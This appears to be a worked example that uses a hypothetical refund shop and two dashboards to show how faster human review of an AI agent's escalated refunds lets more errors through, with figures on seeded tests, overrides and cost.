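Suppose the refund shop handles 4,000 requests a month in May and June. Each month, the agent escalates 800 of them to two part-time reviewers, who each work 20 hours a month at $35 an hour. The reviewers spend three minutes on each proposal in May, and in June the manager sets a target of 90 seconds.

The new dashboard keeps the original three figures without their arrows and adds measures of benefit. A finance employee runs 50 seeded tests, reviews 200 refunds that the agent settled alone and rechecks the overrides. Each missed error eventually costs the shop $80 on average.

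| Measure | Dashboard | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per decision | Both | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Escalation rate | Both | 20% | 20% |
| Resolution rate | Both | 80% | 80% |
| Seeded errors caught | New only | 40 of 50 (80%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Override rate | New only | 10.5% | 7.5% |
| Correct overrides | New only | 64 | 40 |
| Estimated errors that reviewers missed | New only | 16 | 40 |
| Errors in the random re-review | New only | 4 of 200 | 4 of 200 |
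| Review wages and losses from errors, per request | New only | $1.95 | $2.26 |

On the original dashboard, June looks like a success. Review now takes 20 hours instead of 40, and the other figures haven't changed, so the manager decides that one reviewer is enough.

The figures on the new dashboard support hiring a third person. The work sent to reviewers contained an estimated 80 errors in each month, so the agent hasn't improved. The reviewers missed 24 more errors in June, which cost $1,920, while the shorter reviews saved $700 in wages. The catch rate fell by 30 percentage points, give or take 18, and even a 12-point fall would have cost slightly more than the wages saved.

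Returning to three-minute reviews takes 40 hours a month. The tests, re-reviews and override checks take about 17 more, which is too much for two part-time employees. The third employee could take over the checks and report to finance. After paying for the longer reviews and the checks, the shop would still be about $640 a month better off than in June.

The same dashboard could also justify cutting review. If reviewers had caught 39 of 50 seeded errors at 90 seconds per review, the longer reviews might have been a waste of time. But an 11-point fall in the catch rate would cancel the saving, and 50 tests a month are too few to rule that out. The shop would need about 160 tests at each speed before it could safely let a reviewer go.
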